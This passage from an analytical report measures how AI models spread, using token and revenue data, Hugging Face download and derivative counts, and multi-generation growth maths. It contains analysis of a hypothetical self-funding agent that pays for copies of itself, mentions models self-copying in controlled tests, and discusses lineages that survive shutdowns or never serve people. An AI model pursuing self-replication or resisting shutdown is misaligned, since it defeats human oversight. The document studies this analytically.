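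The same report also measures agent work in agent-workdays of eight hours each. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, the figure rose from 0.5 to 5.7 per researcher per day. The latter equals 45.6 hours of agent work a day, or 1.9 agents running around the clock, for every researcher. By mid-October more than two thirds of researchers had run at least four agents at once, and over 10% had run at least 16.

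OpenAI's earlier figures used a different denominator. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour in September, up from less than one in June. The September and October figures can't be combined into one series, because researchers don't work eight hours every calendar day. None of these averages separates one model from another, and calculating a total would also require the number of researchers.

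Counts from single experiments are more specific, but they can also mislead because the agents may run only briefly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease* describes thousands of agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind model, analysing data from mouse brain cells in 32 minutes. If there were 5,000 of them and they did nothing else that month, they would add fewer than four copies to the monthly average. OpenAI's 88-hour run of 10,000 agents on a mathematical problem would add roughly 1,200. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* mentions about 1,200 copies in an OpenAI evaluation in July, but that is a peak, and converting it to an average would require knowing how long they ran.

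### Free use, defaults and long answers

A price change usually alters traffic, which makes it hard to tell whether people use a model because they prefer it or because it is discounted. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* describes something close to an experiment. From July 27 to August 14, 2026, OpenRouter's customers could use two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, at half price. Three days into the sale, OpenAI also cut its list prices, which brought the total discount to 60% for Terra and 90% for Luna.

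Daily tokens rose to 5.6 times their earlier level for Terra and 13.8 times for Luna, the two discounted models. Sol launched on the same day but stayed at full price, and its daily tokens rose to only 1.1 times their earlier level, so general enthusiasm for OpenAI is unlikely to have caused the surge. Competing developers' models lost 5.3 percentage points of share to Terra and Luna, and OpenAI's other models lost 1.9.

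At the lowest prices, spending on Luna would have grown to about 1.4 times its earlier level (13.8 × 0.1), and spending on Terra to about 2.2 times (5.6 × 0.4). So Luna grew faster by tokens, but Terra grew faster by revenue. Neither model's weights changed, so a fitness estimate from those weeks describes a model at a particular price, just as the RNA mutant's advantage depended on the chemical in its test tube.

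Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributed the list-price reductions to more efficient serving. A lower price can therefore reflect a fall in the compute used per token. The number of tokens then rises faster than the amount of hardware, and revenue may rise more slowly than either. Fortune (2026) reports that, across the wider market, the price of a token has dropped by more than 90% since 2023, while an index of spending on language models has doubled since late 2025.

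When use is free, revenue no longer indicates how many copies are running. The free version of MiniMax M3.1 Flash handled 12.6 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the late-October week, more than Claude Opus 5.5, and the paid version handled 1.47 trillion. On the last day of that week, the free version was no longer in the top ten, and the paid version handled 678 billion tokens. If the free offer had ended, most of its traffic had not yet moved to the paid version. Free tokens use hardware, so they belong in a count of copies. But a forecast should give them less weight than paid tokens, because somebody other than the user has to keep covering their cost.

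A few large customers can distort the totals too. After the GPT-5.6 sale, only 32% of the more than 100,000 customers who had used Terra or Luna during it were still using either model. Yet the two models' daily tokens were 38% *higher* than during the sale, which suggests that the remaining customers included some very large ones. (OpenRouter had only six days of data, and OpenAI's own price reductions were still in force.)

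Suppose a model's traffic rises from 1 trillion tokens a month to 1.5 trillion, and one new customer accounts for 0.6 trillion. Traffic from all other customers fell by 10%. The copies serving the new customer still count, but the increase depends on one customer's decision, which could be reversed next month. Anyone with access to account data should calculate growth with and without the largest customer.

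Many users never choose a model. Under the plans OpenAI announced in July, people on its Free and Go plans could use Terra in ChatGPT Work and the coding agent Codex, but only those on more expensive plans could choose between Terra and Luna. Terra's popularity among Free and Go users is therefore little evidence of what they would have picked. Defaults in other companies' software have the same effect. Hermes Agent used 1.61 trillion tokens on OpenRouter's list of top apps in mid-September, twice as many as the next app. If its developers changed the default model, OpenRouter's model rankings could shift without any user making a choice.

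Automatic routing causes two separate problems. If a product sends easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, counting by product name attributes usage to the wrong weights. Under OpenRouter's default routing, the customer normally picks the model and the service picks the company that runs it. That choice of company doesn't change the model's token count, but it determines whose hardware runs the copies and who gets paid. About 77% of OpenRouter's requests go to models that more than one company offers.

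Longer answers also raise a model's token count. If model A answers a question in 500 tokens and model B needs 2,000, B has four times the output for the same service. Output also includes the hidden reasoning that some models produce before they answer, as Aubakirova and colleagues note, and it includes failed attempts that a user has to repeat. Counting all these tokens is right for estimating the number of running copies, because a model that writes more occupies more hardware. But it measures demand badly, and counting requests is better. Requests are still an imperfect measure, because one person's instruction to an agent can turn into hundreds of them, and agents now generate most of the traffic. Walker puts agents' use at 131 trillion tokens a week in late September, against 18 trillion from people.

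### Revenue that pays for a rival

Companies usually describe their income as a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Walker's figures allow a rough calculation for OpenRouter as a whole. Its 164 trillion weekly tokens at an average of $0.14 per million come to about $23 million a week, a run rate of about $1.2 billion a year. Since January 2025, when the average price was $0.77 per million, tokens have grown about 330-fold and spending about 60-fold. An AI developer's run rate also covers the whole company, and it includes subscriptions that give access to several models at once. Each model's share of that income therefore depends on the accounting rule used to divide it.

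Even a perfect division of revenue between models wouldn't show which model the money supports. Suppose model A brings in $100 million a month and costs $40 million to run, while the newer model B brings in $10 million and costs $50 million. A's surplus of $60 million covers B's loss of $40 million. The company may also move hardware from A to B because it expects B to do better next year, which would leave A with fewer copies even though it brings in ten times as much. Investors' money can also let a company run a model that has hardly any income.

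A company's total revenue can easily hide one of its models replacing another. On Vercel, the share of spending that went to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dropped from 13.2% in July to 4.9% in August. Nine in ten of the teams using it cut back, and they most often switched to Anthropic's Opus 5, which costs about half as much per token. Opus 5's share rose to 22.5%. Anthropic kept most of the business, so its total revenue would give little sign of the switch.

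A model's successor can displace it even when its usage is high. In mid-September GPT-5.6 Luna led OpenRouter's weekly ranking with 17.4 trillion tokens. By late October it was no longer in the top ten, and its successor, GPT-6 Luna, was in sixth place with 9 trillion. OpenAI doesn't publish accounts by model, but some of the money customers spent on the old Luna presumably helped pay for the new one. The new Luna is a competitor of the old one if we define the individual as a set of weights, but possibly its offspring if we define the individual as a design.

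Revenue is a better proxy for the growth of a developer's whole range of models than for the growth of any one model. Companies with higher revenue usually have more hardware, but managers decide which models run on it, and they can ignore current sales when they do.

### An agent that pays for its own compute

An agent could in principle remove this break in the chain. It would earn money, pay for its own compute and spend what was left on new copies of itself. Its reproduction number, the average number of copies it can finance, would be

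$$R = \frac{\text{surplus income over its lifetime}}{\text{cost of starting a copy}}$$

The surplus is income minus everything the agent spends to keep running. The cost of starting a copy includes the money the copy needs before it begins to earn. The number of agents can grow if R is above one and they reinvest all of their surplus, but it falls if R is below one unless somebody subsidises them.

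For example, an agent might earn $60 a day and spend $40 on compute and $10 on other services. If it lasts 90 days, its surplus is $900. With a starting cost of $1,200 per copy, R is 0.75, so 100 agents could finance 75 successors, which could finance about 56. If the price of compute falls by 20%, the daily surplus rises from $10 to $18, the lifetime surplus to $1,620 and R to 1.35. The profit margin is so thin that this modest price change turns a shrinking population into a rapidly growing one.

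The growth might not last. Competing agents also get cheaper compute, and more copies offering the same service will push down the price. If daily income falls from $60 to $52, the surplus returns to $10 and R to 0.75. An R measured with ten agents in a new market is therefore very weak evidence of what R would be with ten thousand.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* has a closely related quantity. It defines an instance's *yield* as the number of new instances that its resources finance in a normal cycle of training and deployment. The word "normal" is important, because it leaves out shared failures. Suppose an agent leaves 1.1 offspring in a normal generation and 0.1 when a shared failure strikes, which happens in 5% of generations. The average is 1.05, apparently enough for growth. But expected log growth is

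$$0.95\ln(1.1) + 0.05\ln(0.1) \approx -0.025$$

so over many generations the population typically shrinks by about 2.4% per generation. An average R above one is necessary for lasting growth, but it isn't sufficient when failures hit every copy at once.

An agent that rents a hosted model can pay to start another agent with the same prompt and software, but it can't copy the weights, so its offspring are copies of its configuration only. The model's provider can end the whole lineage by closing the accounts those agents use. An agent built on an open-weight model can copy the weights too, though it still has to rent or own hardware.

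There is no good public evidence that any agent has an R above one. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* assumes values for the yield and derives their consequences, but doesn't measure the yield of a real system. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, the experimenters replaced every bankrupt agent, so the population stayed the same size whatever the agents earned. Some models have copied themselves to other machines in controlled tests, but that doesn't show they could pay for the copies.

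Convincing evidence would have to include full accounts for a group of agents, with income from customers who have no stake in the experiment and costs that include donated computing credits and any unpaid human help. If an agent reports a surplus of $10 a day but receives $15 worth of free compute, it is losing $5 a day once that compute is counted, and its true R is zero. The accounts would also have to cover the copies for long enough to show whether they earn as much as the original.

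## Measuring open-weight models by downloads and derivative models

Nobody can count the running copies of an open-weight model, but its derivative models are much easier to find. Most developers of open-weight models publish them on the Hugging Face Hub, a public website for sharing models, and people who modify one often upload the result there and name the original. Outsiders can therefore count these derivatives, and they can also see how often people and programs download a model's files. Both counts need considerable cleaning before they can serve as proxies for fitness.

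### How the Hub records descent

Each model on the Hub has its own repository, a folder that holds the weights and some descriptive data. The `base_model` field in that data names the model the uploader started from, and a tag records whether the derivative is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge, or a quantization (a compressed version). Uploaders or their software fill in the field, and nobody checks it.

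Following these tags from child to parent gives a family tree. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) describes the tree of IBM's language model Granite 3.1. The tree contains 147 models in five generations. The original model has 18 children, of which five are fine-tunes and 13 are quantizations (compressed versions). Only two of the fine-tunes have children. Granite's offspring count is therefore 146 if we include every descendant, 18 if we include only direct children, and five if we also leave out quantizations, as the earlier rule for re-uploads requires.

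### Family trees of 1.86 million models

Laufer and colleagues took a snapshot of the metadata for all 1.86 million public models on the Hub. They also downloaded the model cards, the documentation pages that about two thirds of the models had. To compare related models, they kept only fine-tuning links. Without merges, each model has at most one parent, so every family forms a tree. They left out adapters and quantizations because these rarely have derivatives of their own.

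This left 191,072 links between a parent and a fine-tune, so only about one model in ten had a recorded fine-tuning parent. The trees are mostly shallow. From the study's counts of family structures, 40,922 of the fine-tunes (21%) had a parent that was itself recorded as a fine-tune, and 10,965 (6%) had a recorded line going back at least three steps. A few parents have most of the fine-tunes, so the average fine-tune has about 1,250 siblings.

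When Laufer and colleagues included every kind of derivative, they found some much longer lines, with a number of models nearly 40 generations deep. It would be worth checking who uploaded these models, because if one developer published each stage of a single training run, the "generations" are stages in one model's development.

Laufer and colleagues also tested whether related models resemble each other, which is Lewontin's third condition. They treated a model's descriptive data as a rough counterpart of DNA. They counted the terms in each description and gave more weight to rare ones, so sharing an obscure dataset raises two models' similarity much more than sharing a very common licence. They then scored each pair from 0 (no terms in common) to 1 (the same terms in the same proportions).

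Models in the same family were much more alike than random pairs, but siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. If children differed from their parent only by random, independent changes, two siblings should differ from each other more than either differs from the parent. Laufer and colleagues conclude that changes are frequent and tend to go in the same direction, so siblings move away from the parent together.

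The way the Hub stores descriptions could also produce this pattern. Siblings share a tag that names their parent, and the parent doesn't have that tag. Siblings may also share terms that the same training software added automatically. The pattern also held for model cards, but cards often name the parent and use templates too. Repeating the comparison without parent names and template text would show how much of the pattern they account for.

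The study gives clearer results for individual traits. Licences changed in 15% of 320,065 parent–child pairs. Laufer and colleagues could order the 20 most common licences so that 84% of the changes went from an earlier licence to a later one, with mostly restrictive or commercial licences at the start and more permissive ones at the end. For example, Google's Gemma licence requires people to pass on its terms. When a child of a Gemma-licensed model had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such requirement. Some of these changes may breach the parent's licence.

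Child models also listed fewer languages than their parents, and the lists shifted towards English. The listed task, such as translation or classification, changed in 23% of parent-child pairs. About 95% of those changes followed a single order, from basic language processing through text generation to classification and reinforcement learning. Children's model cards were about half as long as their parents'.

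Laufer and colleagues suggest that these trends reflect market pressures or developers' preferences. Software defaults are another possible explanation. About 30% of derivative models had cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically", and a template that fills in "Apache 2.0" would make licences more permissive even if no developer preferred that. The labels also describe a model's behaviour only loosely. A fine-tune labelled only as English may still work in the 20 languages listed for its parent.

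For fitness, the main lesson is that a trait can spread because copies acquire it, even if models with the trait leave no more offspring than others. (A later section separates this kind of bias from selection.)

### What a download count includes

According to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of about 1,500 leading open language models, the Hub counts every request for a model's files as a download, whether it comes from a person or a program. The number of downloads can therefore differ greatly from the number of running copies. A company may download a model once, store it on its own servers and run 5,000 copies for a year, which adds only one download to the count. A software project that tests its code against the same model 300 times a day, fetching the files again each time, adds 9,000 downloads a month and leaves no copy running.

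Lambert and Brand list several such distortions. The Hub's count misses downloads from other sites, such as ModelScope, and from cloud providers that serve models from their own storage. Automated tests, bots and repeated requests inflate the count, especially for small models, which are convenient for testing.

A model's download count can far exceed the number of times people choose it. According to news.baeke.info (2026), a news digest, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that converts sentences into lists of numbers for uses such as search, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, or more than 7 million a day. By comparison, all of Google's models together had 418 million downloads in 2026, according to a Hugging Face figure that Fortune (2026) reported in August. Many people surely use all-MiniLM-L6-v2, but few of its 7 million daily downloads can come from someone choosing it.

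Older models dominate the rankings too. None of the 25 most downloaded models dates from 2026, and 13 date from 2022. Some of the 13 may be older, because the Hub began recording upload dates on March 2, 2022, and gave that date to everything already there.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used Hugging Face's internal records to remove some of the noise. It counted at most one download per user per day, which would cut the test project's 9,000 monthly downloads to 30 if Hugging Face recognised its machines as one user. It also excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads in total, which removed more than half of the 1.88 million models but only 2.4% of downloads.

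For their third filter, Longpre and colleagues counted a download only if the model was less than a year old. This excludes automated traffic such as downloads of OPT-125M, a small Meta model that hardly anyone uses but that the software vLLM downloads whenever it runs its tests. The filter is reasonable for measuring current popularity, but it would be a bad way to measure survival, because a three-year-old model with a million real users would score the same as one that everybody had abandoned.

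Any download count also depends on who gets credit for a modified model. If someone downloads a compressed version of DeepSeek-R1, we can credit either DeepSeek or whoever compressed it. Longpre and colleagues consider both defensible and use both. The choice matters because groups that repackage other people's models now account for a large share of downloads. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, three such groups had over 22% of downloads, and the largest, lmstudio-community, had 16.4%, more than any original developer. To measure which weights are spreading, we should credit the original model.

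Longpre and colleagues call Hugging Face downloads, once filtered, by far the most reliable measure of open-model use. Four of the nine authors work for Hugging Face, and their filters cannot account for copies that companies run from their own storage. Lambert and Brand argue that other usage data correlate strongly with downloads. Both kinds of data show a broad shift from American to Chinese models, but they differ on which models lead. Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, leads in downloads, while DeepSeek led among open models on OpenRouter in January 2026, with 31% of tokens. Downloads may therefore track large trends well but be unreliable for judging which of two models people run more.

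### A growth curve with a fitness parameter

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, tried to predict how many fine-tunes a model would eventually have. They borrowed an equation that three network scientists had developed in 2013 to describe how scientific papers gather citations. If $D(t)$ is the number of fine-tunes a model has at time $t$ after its release, then

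$$D(t) = m\left[\exp\bigl(\lambda\,\Phi(z)\bigr) - 1\right], \qquad z = \frac{\ln t - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 as time passes. The immediacy $\mu$ determines how soon interest arrives, and the longevity $\sigma$ determines how widely it is spread over time. Bhandari and colleagues call the third parameter, $\lambda$, relative fitness. In the citation model, $m$ was 30, to reflect the number of references in a typical paper. Fine-tuning has no obvious equivalent, so they set $m$ to 1.

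A model with $\lambda$ = 7, $\mu$ = 2 and $\sigma$ = 1, with time in months, would have about 121 fine-tunes after a year. As $\Phi$ approaches 1, the total levels off at $e^7 - 1$, or about 1,096. With $\lambda$ = 8 and the same timing, the model would have 241 fine-tunes after a year and eventually about 2,980. Raising $\lambda$ by 1 therefore multiplies the final total by about 2.7.

Bhandari and colleagues judge that the curve fits the data reasonably well for most models. They publish parameters for the 50 models with the most fine-tunes and mark ten of these fits as failures. All ten models came out in the second half of 2024, a few months before the paper, so the method failed on many of the new models for which a forecast would have been most useful.

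Another ten have values of $\lambda$ above 30,000, which would imply a final number of fine-tunes with thousands of digits. Some values that look ordinary are also far too high. Qwen1.5-0.5B, a small language model, has a $\lambda$ of 21.2, which implies that its total would level off at about 1.7 billion fine-tunes. This is probably because these models' growth had not yet slowed, so many combinations of the three parameters fit the early data about equally well but imply very different totals.

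The published values also don't seem to match the paper's units. With time in months, the equation gives Qwen1.5-0.5B about 6.4 million fine-tunes after one year, more than three times the total number of models in Laufer and colleagues' snapshot. With time in years, it gives about 41,000, which is more believable. The units are worth checking before reusing the table.

As estimated here, $\lambda$ measures popularity rather than fitness. Bhandari and colleagues estimate it from the number of fine-tunes, so it can't also explain that number, which is the circularity problem again. It also isn't relative, as biological fitness is, because the equation for one model includes nothing about its rivals.

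The measure would be more useful if a value fitted to a model's early months predicted its later ones. Bhandari and colleagues make one such forecast, for downloads rather than fine-tunes. From 20 days of data, they expected DeepSeek-R1 to pass 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days, or by early April 2025. In Lambert and Brand's data, all the leading open language models together had 339 million downloads by March 2025. The two counts use different filters, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A fair test would fit the curve to each model's first six months, predict the next year, and compare the errors with those of a simple rule, such as assuming that growth continues at its latest monthly rate.

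### Qwen and Llama compared

Qwen and Meta's Llama are good families to compare because each has at some time been the most popular starting point for other developers. Qwen now leads by almost every total, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the measure. In this table, the first two rows come from Lambert and Brand, and the rest use Hugging Face's *hf derivatives monthly* dataset. That dataset's figures for Meta leave out older models, which it lists separately under "facebook".

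| Measure | Qwen | Llama or Meta | Qwen's figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total downloads by March 2026 | 942 million | 476 million | 2.0 |
| Share of new derivatives, February 2026 | 69% | 11% | 6.3 |
| All derivatives | 134,553 | 38,818 | 3.5 |
| Adapters only | 94,320 | 13,225 | 7.1 |
| Fine-tunes only | 28,908 | 21,056 | 1.4 |
| Derivatives per base model | 497 | 539 | 0.9 |
| Fine-tunes per base model | 107 | 292 | 0.4 |

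Adapters account for most of Qwen's lead in derivatives. They make up 70% of its total and take little time and compute to produce, so one person can upload dozens. If we count only fine-tunes, Google moves ahead of Qwen with 32,433. Adding the "facebook" models to Meta's total brings it to 33,112 and puts Meta first. So each of the three companies can plausibly claim to lead in derivatives, or come close, depending on what we count and which accounts we group together.

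The last two rows matter if the individual is a single model. Alibaba has released many more models than Meta, and 271 Qwen models have derivatives, compared with 72 of Meta's. The average Meta model in the dataset has slightly more derivatives than the average Qwen model, and nearly three times as many fine-tunes. Qwen is therefore the more successful family, but its models are not individually more successful by this measure. (Meta's models have also had longer to accumulate offspring, which favours them.)

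Download totals may also favor small models, which attract the most automated traffic. Six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, as many as six competing developers combined. To correct for size, Lambert and Brand compare each model's downloads with a target for models of similar size and age. Two large American models, GPT-OSS 120B and Nemotron 3 Super, reached 17 to 20 times their targets, while the Chinese models DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 fell well short of theirs. This measure is closer to relative fitness than a raw total is, because it compares a model with its likely competitors.

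Better filtering might also change which Chinese developer ranks first. For models created in the year to August 2025, Longpre and colleagues give DeepSeek 9.6% of downloads and Qwen 4.6%. In Lambert and Brand's data, DeepSeek was far behind Qwen by March 2026. The periods differ, and Lambert and Brand leave out models that don't generate text. But counting only one download per user per day probably also contributes to the difference, since it removes many of the repeated requests for small models.

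Qwen's rise also appears earlier in derivatives than in downloads. Its total downloads overtook Llama's in September 2025. Lambert and Brand report that it was the leading choice for new derivatives as early as June 2024, but they attribute that month's unusual figures mostly to spam, and Meta's share of new derivatives peaked two months later, at 44%. The autumn of 2024, after the release of Qwen 2.5, is a safer date for the start of Qwen's sustained rise in derivatives. This suggests derivatives may give early warning of a change in downloads. However, the comparison exaggerates the delay, because it sets monthly derivatives against *total* downloads, and Llama had a large total to overtake. Comparing monthly figures for both would avoid this problem.

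Published totals for Qwen's derivatives differ by a factor of two. Hugging Face's August 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, gives 151,448, with growth of 180 to 210 a day. At that rate, the dataset's figure of 134,553 would be about three months older. Alibaba claims more than 300,000. CCPIT, China's trade-promotion council, gives both figures and says the lower one covers only Hugging Face, which implies that the rest are on other sites. A looser definition of "derivative" could also explain much of the gap. Intelligibberish's *Open Source AI Wins* (2026), a summary of an earlier Hugging Face report, gives about 113,000 derivatives by one method and over 200,000 if every model with a Qwen tag is counted.

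Alibaba's download figure is also hard to reconcile with the independent one. Alibaba claims more than 3 billion downloads in six months, or about 500 million a month. Lambert and Brand counted 154 million in February 2026, the month Alibaba released Qwen3.5. Either downloads more than tripled soon afterwards, or Alibaba includes other sites and kinds of model. In the second case, comparing its total with the Hugging Face figures for Google and Meta, as some of the coverage did, would be misleading.

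### Missing and false parents

All these derivative counts depend on uploaders to declare the base model. Some leave the field blank, some fill it in wrongly, and some name a copy of the model instead of the original. Lambert and Brand counted only derivatives with more than five downloads, but their count still included spam.

Copies cause a large and systematic error in derivative counts. Hugging Face's August report ranks Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-train versions of other people's models, as the third-largest source of derivatives. Many of those derivatives descend from Qwen, but when someone fine-tunes Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model, the tag credits Unsloth.

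Missing tags do little harm to a comparison if every family loses the same proportion, but they can reverse it if the proportions differ. Suppose model A has 1,000 derivatives, 90% of them tagged, because most of its users have software that adds the tag automatically. Model B has 1,200, but only 60% are tagged. The Hub would then show 900 derivatives for A and 720 for B.

One remedy is to infer descent from the models' weights. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a child's weights stay close to its parent's. The MoTHer method infers which models are related from the distance between their weights, and which came first from the shape of the weight distribution. It then finds the tree that best fits all the pairs.

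*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for reconstructing lineage trees without the models' weights. It uses only the probabilities that each model assigns to a set of example answers, and some hosted models also provide these probabilities. Fine-tuning a model on a task raises the probabilities it assigns to examples from that task, and its descendants usually keep some of this increase.

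The method compares every possible parent-child pair on each task. If the candidate is the true parent, the child should have improved on one task and changed little on the others. The score is the largest improvement minus either the second-largest improvement or the largest decline, whichever is greater. In a hypothetical example, a model improves on its parent by 0.40 in translation and 0.02 in everything else, which gives a score of 0.38. Its parent had learned maths, so the model improves on its grandparent by 0.40 in translation and 0.35 in maths, which gives a score of only 0.05. An algorithm then picks the tree with the highest total score.

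Ogawa and colleagues tested this on 25 small trees they had made themselves, each with seven or nine models. With the actual training examples, the method identified 74% of parents correctly, compared with 32% for naming the original model as every model's parent. A simpler version, which works out which tasks each model has learned and looks for a parent that has learned one fewer, identified 84%. With similar examples that the models had not trained on, the main method fell to 56% and the simpler one to 50%. With those same examples, the main method identified only 23% of parents on the trees built from the largest starting model, which was worse than naming the original every time.

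An accuracy of 56% is too low for estimating fitness. Suppose models A and B are the only candidate parents, A has 60 offspring and B has 20, and the method picks the wrong parent 44% of the time. It would assign about 42 offspring to A and 38 to B, so a threefold difference would almost disappear.

For open-weight models, however, analysts can use the weights themselves. As a reference, Ogawa and colleagues also built trees from the distances between models' weights, and recovered every link in every tree. Those distances don't show which of two linked models is the parent, but that follows if we know which model the tree began with. This is a very good result for tidy trees of up to nine models. The Hub would be much harder, since 1.86 million models form about 1.7 trillion pairs. An analyst would first have to narrow each model's candidate parents, for instance to models with the same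 architecture and earlier upload dates.

Ogawa and colleagues' method also assumes that no model in the tree is missing, but some always will be on the Hub, because people delete models or never publish the intermediate ones. If A's child B has disappeared and B's child C remains, a method that must give C a parent will assign it some other model. If that model is A, then A's grandchild is counted as its child. The method also requires the analyst to know every task used in training, and it can't handle merges. For now, inferred parents are best used to check declared ones and to fill gaps where the evidence is strong.

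### A checklist for cleaning a derivative count

Suppose 10,000 repositories list model X as their parent. The numbers in this example are invented, but the order of the steps matters because each step starts with what remains after the previous one.

1. Write down the date of the snapshot and what counts as X. Decide whether other sizes of the same model belong to it, because the Hub treats each size as a separate original.
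2. Remove compressed versions and other re-uploads, unless the compression changed the behaviour under study. If there are 2,500 of them, 7,500 remain.
3. Find models that name one of those re-uploads as their parent, and credit them to X. If there are 900, the count rises to 8,400.
4. Remove spam, duplicates and successive stages of one training run. Look for accounts that uploaded hundreds of nearly identical models in a short time. If this removes 3,000, 5,400 are left.
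5. Remove models that don't load or produce gibberish. Testing them all may be impractical, so a minimum number of downloads can serve as a rough substitute, applied equally to every family. Say 1,400 fail, which leaves 4,000.
6. Split the credit for merges. If 600 of the 4,000 are merges with three parents each, they count as 200, and the total is 3,600.
7. Estimate how many derivatives have no tag. If 20,000 untagged models have the same architecture as X, compare the weights of a random 500 with X's. If ten turn out to be derivatives, there are probably about 400 in all, which brings the total to 4,000. With only ten found, the true figure could easily be half or twice that.
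8. Separate adapters from fine-tunes. A total of 3,000 adapters and 1,000 fine-tunes describes a different kind of success from the reverse.
9. Compare models over the same length of time since release, such as their first 12 months, and divide a family's total by the number of models in it if the question is about individual models.
10. Repeat the count with a stricter and a looser rule at each doubtful step. If X beats its rival only when the minimum number of downloads is five and loses when it is 50, the data do not settle which model is fitter.

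## Measuring fitness over several generations

A cleaned count of derivatives shows how many offspring a model left, but not what became of them. A model with 1,000 fine-tunes that nobody builds on may eventually leave fewer descendants than a model with 50 whose own fine-tunes keep multiplying. The analyst has to follow descendants over several generations to tell the two apart, and multiply the growth factors of each generation together because growth compounds.

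### Why averages mislead

Suppose each member of lineage A leaves 4 offspring in one generation, 0.25 in the next, then 4 again, and so on. The lineage returns to its starting size every second generation, because 4 × 0.25 = 1, even though the average of 4 and 0.25 is 2.125. Each member of lineage B leaves 1.2 offspring every generation. If both lineages start at the same size, A leads by 4 to 1.2 after one generation and by 4 to 3.6 after seven, but it is behind after every even-numbered generation. From the eighth generation on, B is always ahead.

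The average that predicts this is the geometric mean. If a lineage grows by factors $w_1, w_2, \ldots, w_t$ over $t$ generations, its geometric mean fitness is

$$G = (w_1 w_2 \cdots w_t)^{1/t}$$

The geometric mean is 1 for lineage A (over any even number of generations) and 1.2 for lineage B. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so ranking lineages by geometric mean gives the same order as ranking them by average log growth, which is 0 for A and 0.18 for B.

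Expected log growth, the measure of fitness in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, extends this to uncertain conditions. If a failure strikes every copy in the lineage at once with probability $p$ per generation, and copies leave $g_1$ offspring on average when that happens and $g_2$ otherwise, it is

$$I = p\ln g_1 + (1-p)\ln g_2$$

In a large lineage, the luck of individual copies averages out within a generation, so only the shared conditions still vary. Lo and Zhao show that a lineage's observed log growth per generation then settles towards $I$, and that a type with a higher $I$ eventually outnumbers one with a lower $I$ by any factor. (How long "eventually" takes is the subject of a later section.)

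The example of the self-funding agent showed that shared failures can cancel out the growth expected when copies average more than one offspring, but independent failures don't have this effect in a large lineage. Suppose a copy leaves 1.3 offspring in normal conditions and 0.1 after a failure, with a 10% chance of failure per generation. The expected number of offspring is 1.18. If copies fail independently, the lineage grows by 18% per generation and is 27 times its original size after 20 generations. If each failure hits every copy at once, typical growth is only 0.6% per generation. With two failures in 20 generations, the most likely number, the lineage grows by 12% in total.

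AI models are particularly exposed to shared failures. Lo and Zhao mention flaws in shared weights or infrastructure, interruptions in hardware or energy supply, and coordinated shutdowns. A short record may contain none of these. In the example above, the chance of ten generations without a failure is 35%, and an analyst who saw only those ten would estimate a fitness of 1.3. Pooling the histories of many models gives a better estimate of how often failures happen than waiting for one model to fail.

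Rare failures can also reverse a ranking. In the earlier example of copies that either serve people or don't, a lineage that never serves has 2 offspring per copy in a normal generation, so it ranks above a lineage in which half the copies serve, which has 1.9. But the first shared failure wipes out the lineage that never serves, because people restore only the copies that served.

That result depends on people restoring the right copies. To allow for mistakes, Lo and Zhao assume that people restore a copy that served with probability $s$ and one that didn't with probability $1-s$. With the numbers in the example, selection favours some service only if $s$ is above about 0.74. Counts from normal generations wouldn't reveal this, because people haven't yet had to choose which copies to restore.

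If fitness is zero in a single generation, the geometric mean is zero, however well the lineage did before. That is correct for an extinct species. But a retired model whose weights survive may run again, so the analyst should state whether a zero in the count of running copies is final.

### Designs as a branching tree

Lo and Zhao assume that offspring have the same type as their parent, so a lineage's growth depends only on its type and on shared conditions. If AI models design their own successors, a very successful model may design poor ones, and a mediocre model may start a lineage that keeps improving. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, by Kenneth Harris, covers this case.

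Harris represents possible programs as an infinite branching tree, in which each program's successors are its branches. DNA mutations are roughly reversible, but the model has no route back to an earlier design. Two quantities determine what happens. $Q_{nm}$ is the probability that program $m$ proposes program $n$ as its successor, and it depends only on how $m$ works. The fitness $f_m$ is the compute that humans allot to $m$'s descendants. If $y_m(t)$ is the amount of program $m$ in generation $t$, then

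$$y_n(t+1) = \sum_m Q_{nm}\, f_m\, y_m(t)$$

Starting from one unit of program $n$, let $Z_n(s)$ be the total amount of its descendants after $s$ generations. The lineage exponent is

$$g_n = \lim_{s\to\infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s}$$

A program's long-run fitness is the factor by which its lineage multiplies per generation, averaged over the very long run. It equals the geometric mean, across generations, of the arithmetic mean fitness of the descendants alive in each one. The program's own fitness is only the first of the factors multiplied together, so its influence on the result fades as more generations pass.

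Nobody can observe an infinite number of generations, but the same calculation works for a short record. Here are two models with invented counts:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 12 | 3 |
| Grandchildren | 6 | 6 |
| Great-grandchildren | 2 | 15 |
| Growth per generation, after one | 12 | 3 |
| Growth per generation, after two | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Growth per generation, after three | 1.3 | 2.5 |

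Model A has four times as many children as model B, but they have equal numbers of descendants after two generations, and B has many more after three. The analyst should compare the two over the same number of generations, since an older model has had more time to accumulate distant descendants.

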